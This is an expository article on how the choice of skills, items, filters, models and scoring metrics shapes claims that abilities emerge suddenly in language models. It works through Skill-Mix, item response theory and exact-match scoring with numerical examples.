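# Selection effects in skill-based evaluations of emergent abilities in language models

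## What an emergence claim measures, and where selection enters

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers can improve a model by scaling it up, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and using more computation to train it. As they scale it up, its training loss, or average error in predicting text, falls smoothly and predictably. Scores on particular tests do not always change so smoothly. Some stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then rise steeply, and researchers call the abilities they measure emergent.

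*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' trend. One of the paper's examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 scored close to zero at each size below 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On these figures, most of the rise comes after 13 billion parameters, where Wei and colleagues place the ability's emergence, so the location of the jump is partly a matter of judgement even in a textbook case.

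Researchers disagree about the definition. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for cases in which a model has formed a new, more compact internal representation, which a test score alone cannot show. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found no consensus, though they report that researchers use the 2022 definition most often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that definition, alongside the objection that abilities appear suddenly because the scoring is all-or-nothing.

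A second use of the term concerns a single training run, during which developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold. An early checkpoint takes the place of the small model. Emergence in this sense need not be surprising, since a skill that improves slowly and steadily also crosses the threshold at some point.

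### The parts of a test

Liu and colleagues test skills such as turning a noun into its plural. A *skill* is a named competence that an evaluation sets out to measure. An *item* is one question with its scoring rule. For instance, a model sees the word "mouse" and four possible plurals, and gets a point for choosing "mice". A *task* is a set of items for the same skill or combination of skills. A *scaling curve* plots the percentage of right answers against model size, training compute, training loss or training step. Its *floor* is the score that guessing or total failure would give, which is 25% with four choices and about zero if the model has to write the plural itself.

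Suppose a builder wants to make a claim about 400 nouns, 200 regular ("table") and 200 irregular ("mouse", "crisis"). The 400 nouns are the *target population*, all the skills and items that the claim has to cover. If the builder drops the regular nouns as too easy, the 200 irregular nouns are the *kept set* and the *excluded share* is one half. A *selection effect* is the difference between the results on the kept set and on the target population that is caused by how the builder chose the items.

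Target populations can rarely be listed in full. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) includes a representative sample among the few validity conditions that researchers in the field know well. But a sample can only represent a population that somebody has described. In the 2025 review, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Without a settled definition, the share of the target population that was excluded is also uncertain.

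### Where someone selects

Researchers choose the skills, the items, the filters, the models and the curves they report, roughly in that order.

Selection first enters in the choice of *skills* to test. BIG-bench, the source of many reported emergent abilities, is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, so it covers what they thought worth testing. Wei grants in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody has tested all possible tasks, so the full range of emergent abilities is unknown. The untested tasks also make it hard to say what fraction of skills emerge.

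Evaluators then have to find *items* for each skill. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from readily available datasets. Items chosen this way can leave part of a skill untested. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition taken without a calculator, and its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

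Builders next apply *filters*, which remove items that are faulty, ambiguous or too easy. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models answer truthfully, used a stronger filter, in which its builders curated the questions against GPT-3 models. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3 does not beat guessing on TruthfulQA at any size, while DeepMind's Gopher rises more than 20 points above guessing at 280 billion parameters. The curation partly explains why GPT-3's results stay flat.

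The choice of *models* sets both ends of the curve. Wei concedes that a model with one or two parameters would fail at almost anything, which makes nearly every ability emergent if the range starts low enough. Liu and colleagues left out models below 410 million parameters because those models performed poorly. The upper end matters as much. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance up to its largest size, so an evaluation that stopped there would have found no emergence. Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter, because a 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not.

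The last point where selection enters is the choice of which *curves* to print or analyse. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses 17 of the 130 tasks in its suite for its main analysis of emergence, but also prints the curves for all 130 so that readers can check whether the 17 are typical.

At any of these points, people can select in three ways. Selection *by hand* relies on someone's judgement, as when a builder picks news sources with opposing opinions, and another person cannot repeat it exactly. Selection *by fixed rule*, such as taking every paper in a field after a given date, is repeatable, and anyone can apply the rule to new items and see what it excludes. A fixed rule is not necessarily neutral, as "no regular nouns" shows. Bean and colleagues found selection by hand in 55.2% of benchmarks and selection by fixed rule in 46.2%, with many using both; only 17.1% drew any items at random.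 Selection *by model outputs* keeps or drops an item because of how certain models answered it, as with TruthfulQA. This kind needs the most care in a claim about emergence, because the scores that decide which items stay are of the same kind as the scores on the curve.

### What leaving items out does to an average

How much harm can a missing half do? For an averaged score the answer is exact. Let W be the excluded share. The right answers in the whole population are those on the kept items plus those on the excluded items, and dividing by the number of items gives

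target result = (1 − W) × kept result + W × excluded result.

Rearranged, the selection effect is

kept result − target result = W × (kept result − excluded result).

Survey statisticians know this relation well from nonresponse, where the excluded share is the people who do not answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the bias depends both on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from those who answered. It cites a compilation of 59 studies in which the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the bias. A large W is therefore a reason to look at the excluded items, but it does not prove that the result is distorted. The same report also describes a case where selection distorted a trend. Americans who volunteer answer surveys more readily than those who do not, and as response rates fell, estimates of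 volunteering did not show the decline seen in other measures of social engagement.

To see the same thing happen to a scaling curve, suppose that four models take the plural test, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Kept (irregular) | Excluded (regular) | All 400 nouns | Kept minus all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25 | 30 | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| Second | 25 | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Third | 26 | 58 | 42 | −16 |
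| Largest | 60 | 66 | 63 | −3 |

The score on the kept set stays at the floor for three models and then jumps by 34 points, which fits the 2022 definition. The population score rises at every step, by 7.5, 7 and 21 points. Because the last step is larger, the largest model's score would still have been somewhat surprising, but less so than on the kept set. Extending the average step of the first three models would have given a forecast of 26.5% for the kept set, which is 33.5 points too low. For the population, the forecast would have been about 49%, which is about 14 points too low.

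The excluded nouns are easier at every model size, but the curves differ in shape because the gap between kept and excluded items widens and then narrows as the models grow. If the excluded nouns had been easier by the same 20 points at every size, the two curves would have been parallel. The size of W also matters. If only a tenth of the population were excluded and each group's scores stayed the same, the population would score 25.5, 27, 29.2 and 60.6, which is a clear jump.

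A builder who kept the regular nouns instead would see scores of 30, 45, 58 and 66, a gradual climb that shows nothing about the irregular nouns. Each curve is accurate for the nouns it covers, but labeling either one "forming plurals" is misleading.

Under the second use of the term, selection changes the point at which a skill emerges. If a skill emerges at the first model or checkpoint to score above 40%, it emerges at the fourth on the kept set and at the third in the population. The identity applies to the averaged scores but not to these emergence points, so one has to average the scores first and then find where the average crosses 40%.

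Real test questions can diverge at least this much. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) ran 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. They sorted the questions into ten difficulty groups, based on how well models below the scale where performance jumps had done on them, and scored models with a measure that tracks the probability they give to the right answer. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These opposite movements roughly cancelled, so the overall average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again. A benchmark with only the easy or only the hard questions would have produced a quite different curve.

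Item selection is less likely to reverse the direction of a gain than to change the shape of the curve. The population's gain, like its score, is a weighted average over the kept and excluded items. Suppose that a builder excludes 40% of the items and that the kept set gains 30 points between the smallest and the largest model. The kept items add 0.6 × 30 = 18 points to the population's gain, so the excluded items would have to lose more than 18 / 0.4 = 45 points to turn the gain into a loss. On a test where guessing scores 25%, scores on the excluded items would have to start above 70% and fall to the guessing rate, or fall below it because larger models choose a tempting wrong answer.

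Larger models do worse on some items, but these seem to be a minority. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that they make up 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. If a builder excluded 40% of such a benchmark, including all of these problems, they would make up less than a fifth of the excluded items. Even if scores on every one of them fell from 100% to zero, with the other excluded items unchanged, the average across the excluded items would fall by only about 19 points.

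This protection weakens when the kept set is small. The main analysis of *Logic Before Language* keeps 17 of 130 tasks and excludes the other 87%, so an average loss of about 5 points on the excluded tasks would cancel a 30-point gain on the 17.

Forecasts need the shape of a trend as well as its direction. Wu and Lo give writing malicious code as an ability worth predicting. An evaluator who keeps only the items that small models fail may get no warning before a model can write such code. Such measurements may also come to govern development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal that AI companies adopt limits based on training loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

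## Choose the list of skills

Skill-Mix is a well-documented example of how a list of skills shapes a result. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) aimed to measure whether language models can combine skills they already have separately. Their list has 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). A second list has 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling.

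For each item, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model reads definitions and examples of the skills, writes a short text on the topic that shows all of them, and then gets one chance to improve it. The text may have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show more than one skill. GPT-4 grades the text, with one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit. Yu and colleagues drew 100 combinations for each k, and every model wrote three texts per combination. A combination counted as a success if any of the three earned full marks.

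GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of combinations of two skills (k = 2), 52% at k = 4 and 29% at k = 6. LLaMA-2-70B succeeded on 28% at k = 2 and 2% at k = 3. Combining three or more skills therefore looks like an emergent ability.

### What random drawing covers

There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from a list of 101. Because the evaluation draws these combinations at random, 100 of them are enough to estimate a model's success rate over all of them, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But the estimate holds only for combinations of skills on the list, which people chose by hand.

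Yu and colleagues started from a longer list, taken mostly from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (the understanding of other people's mental states). They kept skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing and that an average college student could understand. They dropped skills that were too specialised for most topics, hard to grade, or, like situational irony (as when a fire station burns down), hard to combine with others. They also dropped skills so common that a model might show them by accident, such as pied piping, the grammatical pattern in "Which house did she buy?", where "house" moves to the front with "which".

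Leaving out skills that combine badly makes the test easier, so the result probably overstates how well GPT-4 combines language skills in general. Leaving out very common skills makes the test harder, but this rule was applied unevenly, since phrasal verbs and subordinate clauses stayed on the list despite being very common in ordinary English. Yu and colleagues released only ten of the 101 skills, to stop developers from training on the rest, so outsiders couldn't check this until *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) listed them all.

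The length of the original list would be useful to know, because the share of combinations excluded grows quickly with k. If the list had 150 skills, the builders would have dropped about a third of them, but 87% of the possible sets of five would contain at least one dropped skill. Builders who want to make claims about combinations should therefore keep the original list and record why they removed each skill.

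### Removing the 17 most frequent skills

Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing common skills from the list. They sampled three-sentence passages from RedPajama, an open collection of training text drawn largely from the web, and asked GPT-4 whether a given skill appeared in each. Seventeen skills appeared in at least 5% of passages. They then recalculated the scores using only combinations that included none of the 17. Both columns of GPT-4's scores below use stricter grading, which gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name.

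| k | All 101 skills | Without the 17 | Combinations left, of 100 | Implied score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 95% | about 69 | 82% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% | about 57 | 59% |
| 4 | 45% | 48% | about 47 | 42% |
| 5 | 24% | 12% | about 39 | 32% |
| 6 | 19% | 8% | about 32 | 24% |

The last two columns are calculations. The first of these gives the expected number of combinations that contain none of the 17 skills, and the second follows from the weighted average in the previous section. At k = 5, removing 17% of the skills removes 61% of the combinations.

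Up to k = 4, removing common skills made no clear difference, since a rise of 3 points is well within sampling error. At k = 5, GPT-4 succeeded on roughly 32% of combinations with a common skill and 12% of those without, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The gap at k = 6 is similar. The choice of skills seems to have mattered most near the limit of the model's ability, and claims of emergence tend to rely on results in that range.

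The choice of skills may also change the shape of a scaling curve. The LLaMA-2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and share their training data. At k = 2, under the stricter grading, they scored 5%, 13% and 25% on the full list, and 3%, 6% and 22% without the common skills. The first curve gains 8 points and then 12, while the second gains 3 and then 16, which looks more like a late jump. The standard errors are two to five points, so the difference is only suggestive.

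### Why frequent skills should come first

Yu and colleagues expected common skills to be easier because of a theory by two members of their team. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that an unknown process picks several skills at random and turns them into a passage of text that a reader can understand only by using all of them. Multiple-choice questions test this understanding. For example, if councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that need the skill.

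The theory then relies on scaling laws. Some training loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called excess loss, falls by about half when developers make both the model and its training data ten times larger. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions fall in proportion to excess loss, so the share of passages with a mistake also halves.

Suppose we join the passages two at a time. A joined passage contains a mistake if either half does, so its error rate is at most twice that of a single passage. After the tenfold scale-up, this is no higher than the error rate on single passages was before. Because a joined passage contains random pairs of skills, the theory guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs that it guaranteed the smaller one on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this guarantee to sets of four skills.

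Arora and Goyal account for how often each skill occurs by replacing it with a proportional number of copies. They prove that all but a small share of the copies reach a given level of competence. Suppose at most 5% of copies can fall short. All copies of a skill have the same competence, so a skill with 8% of the copies must have reached the level, but a skill with 1% may not have. The share that can fall short shrinks as models grow, so the guarantee extends to rarer skills.

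This is a lower bound, so rare skills could emerge sooner than the theory guarantees. It also concerns understanding text, whereas Skill-Mix tests writing it. A simpler possible explanation for GPT-4's drop at k = 5 is that a skill found in one passage out of twenty may appear in a model's text incidentally, which was the reason for dropping pied piping.

A better test of frequency would compare skills that are equally difficult. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) comes close to this with two logical operations. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ and XNOR gives 1 when they agree, but the word "XOR" is about 15 times as frequent in recent text. Several open models had to apply one of the operations after three worked examples. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy substantially, while adding "XNOR" did not help. This supports a role for frequency, although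 two words are a small sample.

The mix of skills should matter as well as their frequency. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) sorts skills into levels and predicts a sharp rise on tasks that need skills from a single level. A task that needs skills from several levels averages curves that rise at different scales, so its curve is smoother. If that is right, a builder who keeps only similar skills on a list makes a sudden jump more likely.

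### Did GPT-4 combine skills in ways it had not seen?

Yu and colleagues used the reduced list to make the stronger claim that more than a third of GPT-4's successes at k = 5 and k = 6 used combinations that never appeared in its training data. They present this as evidence against the view, held by some critics, that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only imitate text they have seen.

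Nobody outside OpenAI can search that data, so they estimate how many combinations it could contain. Let α be the share of all combinations on which the model succeeds. Let p_s be the average frequency of a skill in short passages, p_t the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of passages in the training data. If skills and topics occur independently, an average combination appears in

p_s^k × p_t × L

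passages. Even if no combination appears twice, the training data can cover no more than this share of all combinations. In the worst case, the model succeeds on every combination it has seen. Its successes on unseen combinations then make up at least α − p_s^k × p_t × L of all combinations. For these to be more than a third of its successes,

α − p_s^k × p_t × L > α / 3, and therefore α > 1.5 × p_s^k × p_t × L.

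Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements of sampled passages to estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144 and p_t is at most 0.0022, each with 95% confidence. They take L to be at most 50 billion, the number of sentences in RedPajama. The product is 0.068 at k = 5, so α has to exceed 0.102. At k = 6, α has to exceed only 0.0015.

GPT-4's scores on the reduced list were 0.12 at k = 5 and 0.08 at k = 6. At k = 5, only about 39 of the 100 combinations contained no common skill, so the standard error is about 0.05 rather than 0.03. About five of the 39 were successes, and two grading errors could bring the score below the threshold. At k = 6, there were only about three successes in 32 combinations, but a model with a true rate of 0.0015 would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting two or more.

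Errors in skill frequency are a bigger problem than sampling error. The formula raises p_s to the power of k, so small errors have large effects. The table gives the success rate GPT-4 would need under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Needed at k = 5 | Needed at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Yu and colleagues | 10% | 0.15% |
| Training data of 2 trillion tokens | 17% | 0.25% |
| Pairs of skills 10% more common than independence implies | 26% | 0.6% |
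| Skill frequency proportional to passage length | 43% | 3.2% |
| Skill frequency doubled | 327% | 9.4% |
| *GPT-4's score* | *12%* | *8%* |

If p_s is twice as high, the threshold at k = 5 rises 32-fold, to a rate that no model could reach. An average combination would then have appeared about twice in the training data. An increase of just over 3% in p_s is enough to remove the margin at k = 5, while at k = 6 p_s would have to almost double.

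The second row concerns the size of the training data. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for LLaMA-2, and estimated an 11% chance that a random combination at k = 5 had appeared. They add that GPT-4 may have trained on more.

The third row relaxes the independence assumption. Skills probably cluster, since a passage with one rhetorical trick, such as an attack on an opponent's character, is more likely to contain another. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs but found larger sets impractical to check. Small departures in pairs can compound in larger sets. If each of the ten pairs among five skills is 10% more common than independence implies, and these excesses multiply, all five skills occur together 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as often as independence implies. A check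 on pairs could easily miss a 10% excess.

The fourth row adjusts for length. The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but answers may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6, which leaves room for more skills. The row makes the rough assumption that frequencies grow in proportion to length. This adjustment alone does not overturn the result at k = 6, but combined with the second and third rows, it would raise that threshold to about 22%.

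The worst case is harsh on GPT-4, because it assumes that the model finds and reproduces every suitable passage in its training data. If seen combinations were no easier than unseen ones, then with the original values, at least 93% of GPT-4's successes at k = 5 would use unseen combinations. So GPT-4 may well have combined skills in new ways, but the calculation does not show this at k = 5, and at k = 6 it does only if the frequency estimates are roughly right.

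The calculation also depends on the choice of skills. If the 17 common skills were included, the average frequency would be at least 2%, and the threshold at k = 5 would be about 58%, far above GPT-4's 24%. Yu and colleagues could make the argument only for the reduced list, even though GPT-4 did worse on it.

### Holding skills out

Researchers can also test whether an ability extends beyond particular skills by training a model on some skills and testing it on others. Zhao and colleagues divided the 101 skills into 53 for training, mostly literary and rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills from categories such as logic and theory of mind. They had GPT-4 write texts that combined up to three skills, then fine-tuned (trained further) two smaller models on 13,957 of the successful texts. On sets of three held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B's from 8% to 49%.

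The models had seen the held-out skills during this training, but only one at a time, so the experiment tests new combinations rather than new skills. Better knowledge of the individual skills does not explain LLaMA-2's gain, because a version trained only on single-skill texts reached just 5%.

Splitting by category made the two halves unequal in difficulty. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 succeeded on 28% of held-out pairs and 17% of training pairs, and Mistral on 48% and 18%. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 succeeded on 78% of held-out pairs and 51% of training pairs. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model learned most about the combinations it had not practised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model could already combine the held-out skills better, or that the training skills are harder to combine.

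They also worried that each half might be easier than the full list, because two rhetorical skills may fit together more easily than a rhetorical and a logical one. So they tested the models on the full list. At k = 3, LLaMA-2 scored 33%, between its 24% on training skills and 37% on held-out skills. Mistral scored 54%, higher than on either half. About three quarters of random sets of three skills from the full list include skills from both halves, so mixing the halves does not seem to have made the task much harder.

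A random split would have balanced the difficulty better, but it would have put closely related skills on both sides. Zhao and colleagues split by category to avoid that, but this only partly worked. For example, the "accident" fallacy, which applies a general rule to an obvious exception, is a training skill, while the statistical syllogism, the form of argument in which this fallacy occurs, is held out. One way to check whether difficulty affected the results is to repeat the experiment with the training and held-out skills swapped. If the models improve about equally in both directions, differences in difficulty are a less likely explanation.

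Other researchers have reused Skill-Mix on a smaller scale. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports scores for DBRX-132B with standard errors as large as 24.5 points, as one would expect from five combinations. Berthon and colleagues used only the ten skills that Yu and colleagues had released, and trained on two that their base model did badly on. Choosing skills by a model's failures tends to exaggerate later gains, because a low first score may be partly bad luck.

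### Lists that models make

Builders no longer have to write the list themselves. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, including Arora, 2026) used language models to compile 558 skills in nine domains. For six domains, a model labelled each question in existing datasets with three to five skills. The team then grouped similar labels automatically and reviewed the groups by hand. For the other three domains, where questions have no single right answer, a model wrote the list directly. The paper's benchmark, Skill²-Bench, chains two to ten questions from different domains so that each step depends on the one before. The best of the 12 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.8%.

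The list is much longer than Skill-Mix's, but it is uneven. It has 186 skills in mathematics, 137 in science, 14 in logic and 12 in creative writing. These numbers partly reflect how varied the source questions were and how finely the model divided them. The creative-writing list has entries as broad as "storytelling", while Skill-Mix separates hyperbole from litotes (understatement by denying the opposite). However, Skill-Mix has no mathematics or programming skills.

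When domains contain different numbers of skills, evaluators must decide how to weight them. He and colleagues balanced their test across the nine domains, so a creative-writing skill counts about 15 times as much as a mathematical one. On the chained tasks, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 25.5%, 37.4% and 44.9% on coding, but 12.0%, 12.6% and 14.8% on mathematics. If coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science count equally, the models average 15.8%, 22.1% and 26.0%, and the first gain is larger. If each domain counts in proportion to its number of skills, they average 18.4%, 22.5% and 27.2%, and the second gain is slightly larger. These differences are small, but they come entirely from the weighting, because the models and answers are the same.

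Each way of making a list misses certain skills. People who write lists by hand tend to leave out skills that their textbooks do not cover or that are hard to define or grade. Lists extracted from existing questions leave out skills that no one has written questions for, which may include the new abilities an evaluator most wants to notice. A model that writes a list without source material is likely to name familiar, general skills and miss specific ones.

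Human review does not fully solve this, because reviewers spot wrong labels more easily than missing ones. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a more careful form of extraction. GPT-4o explains its answer to a question step by step and names the skill used in each step at several levels, from broad to narrow. A second model or a person can check each label. An evaluator can also repeat the analysis at different levels to see whether a jump depends on how broadly the skills are defined. But the method cannot find a skill that none of the questions requires.

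Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many skills both leave out, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose that a person and a model each list 100 skills for the same domain, at the same level of detail, and 40 appear on both lists. If the lists were independent, the domain would have about 100 × 100 / 40 = 250 skills. Together the lists contain 160, so the excluded share would be about 36%. But the model was probably trained on textbooks the person has read, so the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true share is likely to be higher.

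## Check the difficulty, answer length and scoring of the items

Once evaluators have a list of skills, they need items, and the difficulty of those items can decide whether a curve looks emergent. Item response models, which come from psychology and human testing, make this effect easy to calculate. Such a model gives the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. A version suited to multiple-choice questions is

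P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The floor c is the chance of guessing right, and a sets how steeply P, the chance of success, rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is halfway between c and 1.

Suppose five models have abilities from −2 to 2, every item has four options (c = 0.25), and a = 2. The table shows their expected percentage scores on three sets of items.

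| Ability of the model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at difficulty 1 | 25 | 26 | 34 | 62 | 91 |
| Equal numbers at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 35 | 48 | 62 | 77 | 90 |
| All items at difficulty −1 | 34 | 62 | 91 | 99 | 100 |

Every row shows the same models, and their ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the scores follow different patterns on hard, mixed and easy items. On the hard items, scores start near the guessing rate and then climb 57 points over the last two steps, which looks emergent. On the mixed items, they rise by 13 to 15 points at every step. On the easy items, progress seems to stop halfway along the series. An evaluator who predicted the fourth model's score from the average gain across the first three would be about 24 points too low on the hard items and within about a point on the mixed ones.

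Scores tend to rise steeply when items are similar in difficulty and more gradually when difficulty varies widely. Builders can check for this by plotting easy, medium and hard items separately. If a single ability explains the results, the curves will have similar shapes but rise at different points.

The same arithmetic can make progress appear to move from easy tasks to hard ones. As ability rises from −2 to 0, the easy set gains 57 points and the hard set gains 9, and from 0 to 2 these gains are reversed. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems on tasks labelled with the time they take a human expert. Newer language models seemed to gain mainly on the longer tasks, but a statistical model with a single rising ability reproduced most of this shift.

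Some of the gain on hard items remained under a stricter test. Meng and colleagues analysed the results of 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that estimate to predict its score on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted score of about 18%. Evaluators can use the same design to test a claim of emergence. If scores on hard items rise by more than the easier items predict, difficulty alone does not explain the jump.

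### Answer length and all-or-nothing scores

Answer length has a similar effect under exact match, a scoring rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
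|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ten-token answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

When answers are ten tokens long, the exact-match score stays near zero as accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, then climbs from 11% to 60% as accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%. With two-token answers, models with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy per token would score 64%, 81% and 90%. A benchmark builder who drops the items with short answers therefore makes the improvement look more sudden.

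In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) base an explanation of emergence on the assumption that the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−L), and the chance of getting n tokens right is about exp(−nL). A model therefore has to halve its loss to do as well on answers that are twice as long. The expected number of wrong tokens, n(1 − exp(−L)), falls much more evenly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of published curves.

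They tested the explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to emerge. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and performance improved smoothly with size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

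Small test sets also make abilities seem to emerge more suddenly than they do. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will probably score zero on a 100-question test, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, even under exact-match scoring.

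Schaeffer et al. (2023) could not query some of the models with reported emergent abilities, so they used published results from BIG-bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. That probability can rise for a long time before it overtakes the others, and the score stays at zero until it does.

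The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-bench uses these two metrics, because common metrics would make up most of such a list anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test that kept the tasks and outputs fixed and changed only the metric. Google's LaMDA models showed emergence on some tasks under multiple-choice grade, but it disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

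### Sharp changes under continuous scores

Wei replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A smoother metric would still be valuable if it could predict when exact-match scores will rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since had some success with forecasts in two steps, from scale to loss and from loss to test scores.

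Wei also gives examples where a different metric does not remove the jump. When models transliterate words into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss curve has a large kink that would be hard to predict. In another BIG-bench example, several metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same scale.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 datasets against training loss. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions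 of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that models gave to the right option. Although this measure is continuous, it also improved sharply only below the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but it can improve without the model giving the right option any more probability. A model that gives 25% to the right option and 75% to one wrong option has a Brier score of 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it gave 25% to each of four options, its score would improve to 0.75. Part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores may therefore have come from less confident mistakes.

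The threshold in this experiment is a bend in the curve, after which scores climb gradually. The value of 2.2 applies only to one text mixture, one tokenizer and one model design. Difficulty may explain why some datasets have a bend and others do not. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improve from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE questions are easier because they concern an article the model can read, while MMLU requires wide knowledge.

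More recent studies have found sharp differences with continuous scores too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

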